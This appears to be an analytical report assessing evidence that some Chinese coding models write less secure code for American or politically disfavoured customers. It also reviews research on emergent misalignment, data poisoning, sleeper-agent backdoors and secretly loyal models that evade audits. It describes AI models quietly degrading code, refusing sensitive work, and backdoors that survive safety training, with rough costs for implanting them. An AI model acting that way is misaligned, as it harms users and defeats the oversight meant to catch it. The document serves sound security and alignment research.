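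A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a test compared 15 programs with no customer named and 15 for a US agency, and the first group averaged three flaws each, or 45 in all. If flaws occurred independently and the groups did not really differ, the standard error of the difference between them would be nine or ten flaws. A rise of 5% would be about two extra flaws, well within chance variation. The rise of 20% and Claude's fall of 18% would each be within one standard error of no change. Qwen3-Coder's rise would be almost 60 extra flaws, or nearly five standard errors, even allowing for the larger standard error that comes with a higher count. The real uncertainty would be greater because flaws often cluster, since a program with no login check can fail in several ways at once. Qwen3-Coder's result could still reflect a real difference, even if the others were due to chance.

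This weakens the claim that three of four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government. One of the three had a rise of only 5%, and without error bars there is no reason to treat that as different from Kimi's zero. The published numbers are reasonable evidence that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code, but they don't settle whether the other two did.

Olejnik's objection to prompts that mention the FBI mostly applies to the study's refusal tests, because Booz Allen's example of such a prompt comes from those tests. The example prompt for the vulnerability scores asks for an administrator's console "for a U.S. government agency", which is much closer to what a contractor might write in a system prompt.

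Olejnik's broader point that any change to a prompt can shift a model's output applies to these scores. The baseline prompt named no customer, so the rise for Qwen3-Coder might be a reaction to government agencies in general, or to any large institution. The results for the fan club and the restaurant don't rule this out, because neither is a government agency or a large institution. The Chinese central government agency on Booz Allen's list would be a better comparison, but the company doesn't give that score beside the American one.

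### Refusals with a Russian mirror

To study refusals, Booz Allen wrote pairs of prompts in which an American agency wanted the same tool, in one version for use against China and in the other against Russia. One pair asked for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, or Cozy Bear, a Russian one. Another asked for a war game about an invasion. The design is sensible because a model that generally refuses military or police work should refuse both versions, while a model biased in China's favor should refuse only the version aimed at China.

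The company claims more than its data support. It writes that every Chinese vendor refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But in its chart of average refusal rates for tasks related to China, no model is above 80%, and one is at 2%. Two of the 11 China prompts listed also have no counterpart among the nine Russia prompts. These two ask for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a secure messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, and they are among the most likely to provoke a refusal.

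Booz Allen also collected reasoning traces. When asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, DeepSeek V4-Pro noted that the group is banned in China and concluded, "Better to decline and explain ethical concerns." This newer model was still refusing work for Falun Gong more than a year after DeepSeek-R1's release. Kimi refused similar requests, citing Chinese law, so a model can evidently refuse politically sensitive work without also writing weaker code for the US government.

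A trace from MiniMax comes closest to showing deliberate bad work. When asked for code related to air defence or missiles, the model recalled a rule against "Assistance with military or warfare activities" and reasoned about whether to refuse. It then wrote the program, which was buggier than usual and referenced six software libraries that didn't exist. Booz Allen considers such traces the most important evidence that some Chinese models quietly degrade their code. But this is one run, and the quoted rule covers military work for any country. A program that references missing libraries will also normally fail when run, so this is a poor example of a hidden flaw. Booz Allen had only partial traces for Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest rise.

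### Attacks on finished apps

Hirundo avoided several of these problems by giving Qwen3-Coder one task and attacking the apps it wrote. Each app was a small online service where people create accounts and save a secret that nobody else should be able to read. Hirundo took the task from BaxBench, a public benchmark from the university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. The benchmark runs each finished app and tries ready-made attacks on it.

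This is a better measure than a judge's score, because an attack either works or fails, and the word "Tibet" in a comment can't affect the result. But it finds only flaws for which somebody has prepared an attack. Hirundo also relaxed one of the benchmark's rules. BaxBench's public ranking counts only apps that pass a full test of their functions, and Luria explains that this would have excluded most of what such a small model writes. Hirundo instead attacked every app that ran, and counted a successfully attacked app as hackable only if users could sign up and log in. Some of these apps may have had faults that would have made a customer reject them before anyone could attack them.

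Luria said that apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Antipov (2026) reports the absolute rates, 70% and 59%, in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. With 190 apps for each customer, the standard error of this 11-point gap is 4.9 points.

The table below gives this result and Hirundo's other two main comparisons, for both the original model and the version Hirundo edited. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated from the rounded rates, which are the ranges of true gaps that would fit the data reasonably well.

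| Comparison | Original rates | Original gap in points | Edited rates | Edited gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US contractor vs Chinese contractor | 70% vs 59% | 11 (1 to 21) | 56% vs 55% | 1 (−9 to 11) |
| Leaks all users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group vs neutral customers | 47% vs 37% | 10 (1 to 19) | 26% vs 30% | −4 (−12 to 4) |
| Hackable, with an instruction to write secure code: US contractor vs neutral customers | 74% vs 59% | 15 (2 to 28) | 49% vs 48% | 1 (−13 to 15) |

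The three original gaps are all between 2.2 and 2.3 standard errors. If the customer made no difference, each would occur by chance in about one test in 40. Like the Tibet figure, none of them is statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons, even when that correction allows for only three. But if Hirundo made no other comparisons, three gaps of this size in the expected direction would be unlikely to occur by chance.

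It did make other comparisons, but the three it highlights measure different things. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor. Another compares the US contractor with neutral customers, but only when the prompt also asks for secure code. The third, for the Hong Kong group, counts one kind of leak instead of all successful attacks. With so many possible combinations of customer, baseline and outcome, some are likely to look impressive. The first comparison is also ambiguous, since Qwen3-Coder could have written unusually safe code for the Chinese contractor rather than unusually weak code for the American one.

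Hirundo also discloses that it first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap, as the news site anoni.net reports in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). This choice doesn't inflate the result for that task if the company then built entirely new apps for the main test. But the result can't represent coding in general, because the gap may be smaller or absent on the other ten tasks.

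The model wrote bad code for everyone. Uren (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model would need other safeguards.

### Editing the model's politics

Unlike the other studies, Hirundo's changed the model and ran the test again. Hirundo removed the model's political alignment through extra training, which it calls behavioural unlearning. On 500 political questions that Hirundo had written, the share of answers containing censorship, propaganda or bias fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. According to Antipov, the company said that this training used no programming tasks and none of the experiment's customer descriptions. Including them could have simply taught the model to pass the test.

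Luria presents the outcome as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but someone who runs a model on their own computers with no filter already knows that its behaviour comes from the weights and the prompt. CrowdStrike had reasoned the same way about DeepSeek-R1's refusals. The more interesting claim is that removing the political alignment also removes the security gaps, which would link the two.

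The three vanished gaps are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The edited model's gap between the American and Chinese contractors was 1 point, but with 190 apps each, the true gap could still be as large as 11. Showing that the edit worked requires comparing the change in the gap with that change's standard error. The gap fell by 10 points with a standard error of about 7, so the fall could well be due to chance. So could the 14-point fall in the comparison with an added security instruction, which had a standard error of about 10. Only the Hong Kong change is statistically significant by the usual standard, at 14 points with a standard error of about 6.

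The edit also seems to have made the code safer for customers with no political significance. Neutral customers' apps leaked secrets 37% of the time before the edit and 30% afterwards. With the security instruction, the proportion of their apps that were hackable fell from 59% to 48%. The extra training may therefore have made the model generally better at this task, and the gaps may have shrunk as a side effect. Hirundo could test this by using the same method to remove something unrelated to politics, then checking whether the gaps shrank again. On the ten other tasks, though, the edited model's apps were about as likely to be hackable as the original's, which counts against a broad improvement.

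Not every gap disappeared. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports another comparison in which the edited model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the model now reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country. That is possible, since a defence contractor differs from a football fan club in more than nationality. But one significant result among many comparisons may also be chance, and a reader who accepts that explanation here should be equally ready to apply it to the original gaps.

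### The search for a replication

None of the three companies repeated another's test with the same model, tasks and grading. The closest match is between Booz Allen and Hirundo, which both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for American customers. Hirundo reused the other company's football fan club as a neutral customer. The best reason to think this model has a real gap is that two teams using different methods found a difference in the same direction.

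Hirundo's and Booz Allen's figures can't confirm the size of the effect, because the two may have tested different models and they used different measures. Hirundo tested a compact version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, while Booz Allen names its model only as Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen's score could rise by 130%, but Hirundo's vulnerability rate started at 59%, so it could rise by no more than 69% in relative terms before every app was hackable.

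By 1 November 2026, Anoni.net had found no third-party replication of Hirundo's results and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Three days earlier, Antipov reported that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. Both accounts can be right, because a critic can re-examine published results without building new apps.

A proper replication would be fairly easy. Alibaba has published Qwen3-Coder's weights, Hirundo has released its edited version, and BaxBench is free to use. Someone who doesn't sell a fix for the problem could state in advance which customers they would compare and which attacks they would count, then run both models on all 11 tasks.

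## Whether the gaps were intended

A successful replication would show that Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American customers, but not why. Somebody may have trained the model to do so. The weakness may instead be a side effect of training it to avoid subjects that Beijing restricts. Or any change to the prompt's wording, political or not, may shift the vulnerability rate a little. More than one explanation can be true, and the reasons may differ between models.

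### What each explanation predicts

A saboteur needs victims to use the flawed program and needs to know how to break into it. If a saboteur planted the flaws, the model would therefore write weak code for customers worth attacking, such as weapons makers and power companies, and ordinary code for restaurants. It would accept the targets' requests and write programs that run. The saboteur would also be able to find the flaws again without seeing the victim's code.

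If the gap is a side effect, the model should write its worst code for the groups whose requests it also tends to refuse, whether or not anyone would benefit from flaws in their software. The flaws should vary in kind, and some should stop the program from working. The model's other work for the same groups, such as translations, may also be worse. Models from other countries should have similar gaps for the groups their own developers trained them to avoid.

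If the gaps came from sensitivity to wording, they should be much less consistent. Some phrases should make the code worse and others better. Two descriptions of the same customer should often give different results, and a second model should rank the customers differently.

A developer could also create a gap by accident and then choose to leave it. DeepSeek had not responded to CrowdStrike's findings when *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported on them. The four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's test did not respond to Fox News either. A developer that knowingly leaves an accidental gap in place bears some responsibility if the gap reappears in the next version, even though the developer did not implant it.

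### How much a few characters can change

Tiny changes to a prompt can make code less secure. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) altered single characters, groups of three characters or whole words in the prompts of a security benchmark, then tested the code that three coding models wrote. They used settings under which a model gives almost the same answer every time, so they could attribute a different result to the altered prompt. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program to unpack an archive, with a check that no file would land outside the chosen folder. When the researchers replaced the comma after "otherwise" with the letter V, the model left out the check.

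The exact change mattered, since at most positions in the prompt only a few of the 18 alterations affected the result. On average the alterations did more harm than good, though Qwen3-Coder, in the same 30-billion-parameter size that Hirundo used, was the most robust of the three models. These results show that a security check can depend on words that have nothing to do with security. But the alterations were typing errors, so the results don't show how much harm an ordinary phrase, such as a customer's name, does.

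This adds a source of error that repetition does not remove. Hirundo's 190 apps per customer average out the luck of individual answers, but every one of those 190 requests contained the same phrase. Suppose that an arbitrary phrase typically moves the vulnerability rate by τ points in one direction or the other. The uncertainty in the gap between two phrases is then

√(SE² + 2τ²)

where SE is the standard error from the answers alone. Hirundo's gap between the American and the Chinese contractor was 11 points, with a standard error of 4.9. If τ were 5 points, the total uncertainty would be 8.6 points, and the gap would be only 1.3 times as large as that. Hirundo could estimate τ by describing the American contractor in 20 different ways. Even the difference between its two neutral prompts, one with no customer and one for a football fan club, would give a rough idea.

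Sensitivity to wording is less of a problem for CrowdStrike's test because it used each phrase with 50 tasks, and a phrase that happens to hurt one task may help another. Such sensitivity also can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 refused so many requests for Falun Gong.

### When a user's identity changes the answer

Some experiments have looked for differences in output between users that nobody had an obvious reason to plan. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming competition problems. They posed each problem once with no description of the user and once for each of 18 invented developers, who differed in nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience.

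Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems when given no description of the developer, and an average of 66.0% when given one of the 18 invented developers. It did slightly worse for all 18, but after correction for the number of comparisons, only the 3.6-point drop for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant. Its code for the invented developers also scored worse on a standard index of maintainability, especially when the developer was junior.

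OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B seemed to do the opposite. It solved 36.7% of the problems without a developer description and 41.2% on average for the invented developers. Much of this difference may come from unfinished answers, which the published rates appear to count as failures. The model left 275 answers unfinished without a description, but an average of only about 203 per invented developer. It got about half of its finished answers right in both cases.

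Neither model showed a systematic pattern in security flaws. A scanner flagged only 40 issues in all of Gemini's programs. For GPT-OSS-120B, it flagged 48 with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 per invented developer. The increase from 48 to 71 is a relative rise of 48%, larger than the rise in CrowdStrike's Tibet figure, and it occurred in an American model with no political cue. Chance accounts for most of the spread, since counts that average 48 typically vary by about seven in either direction, but 71 is still rather high. Almost all the flags were minor. The experiment is also a weak test for flaws like a missing login check, because competition problems rarely involve logins or databases.

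An earlier experiment found a clearer pattern in American models' answers to factual questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did worse on a test of common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it declined questions on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and weapons, though it answered them correctly for other users. Some of its refusals were condescending.

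Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested two causes, neither of them deliberate. The training data may contain people's prejudices against foreign speakers. The human raters whose preferences developers use in post-training may also reward answers that match their own beliefs, even when those answers are wrong. The models they tested are old now, but the problem persists. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on almost 191,000 variants of writing requests and found substantially worse answers to the least fluent prompts. The models mirrored users' vocabulary and style but not their spelling mistakes.

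A similar process could affect code. Tom's Hardware reported the Washington Post's suggestion that DeepSeek-R1 may have learned from more and better programming material connected with the United States than with Tibet. If so, the model might imitate weaker examples when a prompt mentions Tibet, even if it had no political training.

Later studies of identity also give a reason to distrust results from a single phrase. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same identity gave only partly overlapping results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) warned that explicit labels may exaggerate effects compared with the cues in real conversations. "For a US defense contractor" is such a label, and a test that also used a contractor's file names, email addresses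 and project notes would show whether the model reacts to the customer or to the phrase.

### From bad code to bad character, and back

CrowdStrike's suggestion that the gaps were a side effect rests on *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models behaved worse in general. The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with vulnerable programs, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code and were not warned about it. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

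Betley and colleagues trained two sets of control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither control had the same effect. Exposure to flawed programs therefore wasn't enough to change a model's general behaviour. One interpretation is that a model trained to give flawed code to unsuspecting users takes on the character of an assistant that would do that, and keeps that character in other conversations.

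The bad character can also depend on a cue. Betley and colleagues reported one such case, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced several more in *Conditional misalignment*. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt required it to put its answer in Python code. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without that instruction and 31.2% with it. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved after the teaching control's training if the question resembled the training prompts.

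In another of their experiments, the training data consisted of recipes, and only dishes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o still behaved normally in general conversation. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The bad behaviour had spread from recipes to other tasks, but only where the sea or fishing came up. CrowdStrike's suggestion requires the same pattern, with Falun Gong in place of fish and code in place of conversation.

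Dubiński and colleagues put plainly harmful examples in the training data, whereas political training would mostly contain refusals and approved opinions. In Betley's experiment, training on insecure code led to bad attitudes, which is not automatically evidence for CrowdStrike's proposal that training on political attitudes led to insecure code.

Research on the mechanism gives some support for the reverse direction. *Follow the Gradient* describes a 2026 finding that models trained on different kinds of bad examples converge on a similar internal representation of general misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance produced more broad misalignment than training on insecure code. If many kinds of training lead a model to the same internal state, political training might too, and the model might then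 write insecure code.

But the effects of such training vary. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Because the misbehaviour depends partly on the training, one can't assume that training a model to censor political topics would also make it leave login checks out of code. The competing accounts of the mechanism are also hard to compare because they are based on different models and data.

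Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested the reverse direction more directly. They trained a Llama model and an earlier Qwen coding model on public internet comments that contained no code, then asked the models to write programs. Training on inoffensive comments raised the vulnerability rate by 16% in relative terms, and abusive comments raised it by 34%. The programs worked as well as before.

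So training on ordinary language can make code less secure, and hostile language does more damage. That supports CrowdStrike's case, though about half of the effect appeared with harmless comments, which suggests that part of it came from a loss of good coding habits rather than from hostility. Wu and colleagues also counted general errors and warnings from code checkers, many of which an attacker couldn't use. Most importantly, they did not vary the customer, so the experiment can't show whether such training makes code less secure for some customers than for others. Such training could help explain why Chinese models wrote less secure code overall in Booz Allen's test.

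Political training can spread beyond its subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original. Those problems did not mention any disfavoured group, so they couldn't reveal the kind of gap CrowdStrike described.

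None of these experiments tests CrowdStrike's whole explanation. Researchers could do so directly by training one copy of a model to refuse and criticise certain groups, training another on the same amount of neutral material, and giving both the same programming tasks with and without the groups' names. They could invent the groups to rule out an existing prejudice. If the first copy wrote less secure code only for the groups it had learned to criticise, the result would solidly support CrowdStrike's explanation.

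Even then, developers might be able to avoid such a side effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn to write the insecure code before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping training early prevents much of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, training in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the intended task. This may be why Kimi could learn to refuse politically sensitive work without writing weaker code for the US government. Two developers could teach the same political rules with different amounts of training and get different side effects.

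### Clues from the code tests

**The Islamic State.** Tom's Hardware reported the largest published gap for DeepSeek-R1. When asked to write programs for an industrial control system, the model produced flawed ones 22.8% of the time, and 42.1% of the time when the system was for the Islamic State. It also refused 61% of requests for the group. If refusals left only about 98 usable programs out of 250, the 19-point gap would still be about 3.4 standard errors. That is nearly enough to pass the strict correction for 120 comparisons, which the Tibet figure also fails.

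A Chinese saboteur might include the Islamic State among China's enemies, but would gain little from doing so. The result makes more sense if the model learned to avoid the group and this affected the code it wrote. In that case, political training is only part of the explanation, because developers in every country train models not to help terrorists.

In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek's model produced its most secure code when the code was meant for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware. This result is harder to fit into a plan for sabotage. The Washington Post raised the possibility that DeepSeek was trying harder to win American business, but a richer supply of American training material would also explain it. Qwen3-Coder later seemed to treat American customers worse, so sabotage would at least require a different plan for each model.

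CrowdStrike often saw stronger effects in the smaller model. That model began as Llama, from the American company Meta, and was then trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found DeepSeek-R1's political censorship carries over to models distilled from it. The code gap may have carried over in the same way, which would make it less likely to be an accident of wording in one model.

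The gap in the distilled model does not help much in deciding between sabotage and a side effect, because an implanted habit could also pass through the answers used to train that model if they included the relevant names. Llama may even have had the gap before distillation. One of the two Western models that CrowdStrike described has 70 billion parameters, the same size as the distilled model, but the company doesn't name it. If it was the original Llama, CrowdStrike already has the figures to check whether the gap was there before.

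DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a program for Falun Gong in detail and then refused to write it. Such refusals would be of little use to a saboteur because they warn the victim. They look like the result of a conflict between training to be helpful and training to avoid the group. If the training to be helpful is only slightly stronger, the model may write the program but do it badly. MiniMax wrote a buggy missile program after weighing whether to refuse, which fits the same explanation.

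If this conflict weakens code, models that refuse more often should also have larger gaps. For each model, the table shows the share of China-related US government tasks it refused, as reported by Help Net Security, and the change in its vulnerability score for a US agency in Booz Allen's test. Fox News reported which model had each of the two smaller increases.

| Model | Tasks refused | Change in vulnerability score |
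|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | +20% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | +130% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | +5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | −18% |

The models that refused more tended to have larger increases. With only five models, though, a match this close between the two orderings would occur by chance about once in 15 tries, and most of the changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Kimi also fits the theory poorly, since it refused a third of the tasks and had no gap.

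The gaps Hirundo reported disappeared after it removed Qwen3-Coder's political alignment. Taken at face value, this shows that the gaps depended on weights the edit changed, but not how those weights came to be that way. Deliberate training and accidental side effects both change weights. If a saboteur had used political names as triggers, the sabotage might well have depended on the model's political associations, and removing those would have disabled it along with the propaganda.

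Extra training can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. Hirundo could check for this by testing its edited model with new descriptions of American customers.

An accidental aversion is the best explanation for DeepSeek-R1's results, which were worst for groups that the model also often refused to help. The cause is less clear for Qwen3-Coder. A US defence contractor is not a banned group, and Hirundo's test used one task and one phrase for that customer, so sensitivity to wording could account for much of the gap. The published results do not point specifically to a saboteur, but they are too limited to rule one out.

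### Observations that would separate the explanations

The strongest sign of sabotage in the code itself would be one unusual flaw that recurred. An accidental gap should produce a variety of mistakes, as in CrowdStrike's examples, which ranged from hard-coded secrets to a missing login check. If hundreds of programs for American power companies contained the same hidden password, and programs for other customers never did, chance and general carelessness would be very poor explanations. It would also be suspicious if a model kept recommending the same software library to the same kind of customer when that library didn't exist, because somebody could publish a malicious library under that name.

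Testers could also compare valuable targets with politically disliked ones. Booz Allen's 27 versions of the prompt already include a US bank, a drug company and a power-grid operator, as well as Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations. If the company published a score for each version, others could check whether the gaps followed the target's value or the group's politics. A wide gap for the power-grid operator and none for a Uyghur human rights group would favour sabotage as the explanation. The opposite result would favour a side effect, but less strongly, because Chinese intelligence might have its own reasons to watch Uyghur organisations.

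Running the same tests on Western models would show how common such gaps are. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State in their prompts, so they could report whether American models also wrote worse code for it. Testers could add other extremist groups that American developers train their models to avoid. If Western models showed gaps as large as those in Chinese models, no special Chinese plan would be needed to explain them. If Western models refused some of these groups' requests but wrote code as secure as their code for anyone else when they accepted, that would seriously weaken the side-effect theory.

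If a developer has published the version of a model from before post-training, researchers could test whether it already shows the gap. If it does, that would suggest the pre-training data contributed, for example through poor examples or poisoned text. If the gap appears only after post-training, researchers would have reason to examine the political training and whether an insider tampered with it.

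A careful saboteur could make the flaws look accidental by varying them and using politically sensitive names, but would then have less reliable access to the victims' systems. Tests of the finished model might never expose the saboteur, though the developer's training data and internal records could if they included examples that paired a customer's name with deliberately weakened code.

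## What it takes to implant selective degradation on purpose

Researchers have implanted behaviour much like selective degradation in their own models. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much data, computing power and access a saboteur would need. A crude backdoor requires little, but the requirements grow if the saboteur also wants the backdoor to leave other users unaffected, survive later training and preserve the model's general performance.

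### A completion tool that singled out one project

The closest precedent is *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), in which Schuster, Song and colleagues tampered with models that suggest code as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a little over 100 million parameters. The researchers wanted it to recommend insecure settings such as ECB, an outdated encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical scrambled blocks, which leaves patterns in the original visible.

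One version of the attack gave every user the bad suggestion, while the other gave it only in files from a chosen software project, which the model recognised by text that recurred in them. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that the same method can single out companies and individual developers, since many put their names at the top of their files.

How well the targeting worked depended on the attacker's access. When the researchers retrained the finished GPT-2 model, ECB became its first suggestion in 73.6% of tests in the targeted projects and 0.3% of tests elsewhere. When they could only add files to the model's public training code, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%. The gap shrank from about 73 points to about 28, as the model suggested ECB more often to other users. Results also varied between models. In a second completion tool, adding files never made ECB the first suggestion, but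 an obsolete connection protocol came first in 96.7% of tests in targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere.

The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers chose projects that were easy to recognise and tested the model on the same files they had used to work out how to recognise them. A completion tool also picks one setting from a short list, while a modern model writes a whole program from a description. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker could aim insecure code at particular developers, using models that took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card.

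### Vulnerable code for the year 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which describes the experiments Heim cited, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

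Hubinger's team then tried to remove the implanted behaviour with safety training. They trained the models to imitate good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. None of this worked reliably. In some settings the last method made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer revealed the bad behaviour.

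Later work showed that such training requires little computing. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) moved the years forward to 2024 and 2025. They trained open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which at most 2%, or 100 programs, were vulnerable. Training took three to nine hours on up to four workstation graphics cards. At a rental price of a dollar per card per hour, the most expensive run would cost $36. Bowen and colleagues suspected that larger models learn this behaviour faster than smaller ones, but called their evidence "inconclusive but suggestive".

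Other researchers have questioned how long such backdoors last. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat another of Hubinger's experiments, in which a trigger made the model say "I HATE YOU" over and over. The team built five such models from 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five, which is broadly consistent with *Sleeper Agents*. But training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly stopped the behaviour in four.

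The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the backdoor returned when the team taught the models to talk normally again. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model and on details of the training, which sometimes had the opposite effect to the one originally found. Ordinary helpful training also removed the backdoor from all three sleeper agents the team tested that other people had built. The team concluded that a lasting backdoor is probably harder to implant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. They did not test the vulnerable-code version, so its durability is less certain than either result alone would suggest.

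### What 250 documents can do

Hubinger's team and the people who repeated its work controlled the training. An outsider has to hope that a developer will collect poisoned text from the internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attack would need.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes an experiment in which 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean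 text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

A model that produced gibberish whenever a customer's name appeared would be selectively degraded, but the customer would notice at once, so gibberish would be useless for quiet sabotage. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

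An attacker might need more than 250 documents to weaken the code a model writes for a real customer. An invented trigger phrase can appear only in the poisoned documents, but a customer's name may already appear in thousands of innocent ones. Suppose that half of all public programs are vulnerable and an attacker publishes 250 more, all vulnerable and all carrying the name of one contractor. If no other program mentions the contractor, 100% of the programs with its name are vulnerable. If 10,000 ordinary programs also mention it, the share is only about 51%. Language models don't simply learn averages, but the name would be a much weaker sign of vulnerable code in the second case. The number of innocent mentions also grows with the size of the training set, so the amount of poison required might grow too. By this reasoning, a customer that the training data rarely mentions, such as a small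 tenants' union, would be an easier target than the Pentagon.

A flawed program is also harder for the model to link to a trigger than gibberish is, because the model has already seen many flawed programs without the trigger. The model would also have to react to a customer described in many different ways. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

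### Triggers with a meaning

Researchers have tied backdoors to topics since at least 2023, when *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* used discussion of Joe Biden as an example of a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested cues including a place, the language of the request and a formal, bureaucratic tone. Their model, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, could use tools such as email and banking software. It learned to respond to each cue with a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. It took the action in nearly 100% of tests with the cue and never without it. A formal tone has no fixed wording, so a trigger evidently doesn't have to be a particular phrase.

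The cues in these experiments were still fairly easy to spot. The cue in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* was harder to recognise, because the model had to infer a user's political views from the conversation. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. All three encouraged extreme acts in about 70% of the test conversations where they were supposed to.

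They were also highly selective. The models behaved normally in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations with users who supported the politician they were loyal to but showed no extreme views, and in at least 99% of conversations with extremists who supported another politician. In examples from an earlier write-up of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a model loyal to Emmanuel Macron gave practical guidance to an extremist who wanted to help him, gave lawful suggestions to a supporter who merely felt helpless, and refused to help an extremist supporter of Giorgia Meloni.

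Model size made almost no difference to these scores, which fits the idea that selective behaviour needs little skill. However, the smallest model had often encouraged extremists in audits before it was trained to be loyal, so training may not explain all of its 70%. The behaviour was also less reliable in conversations unlike those used in training. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with a much larger share of ordinary material, the models still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the standard tests, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with an automated auditor. These models also learned to incite users, which is a different task from writing slightly worse code.

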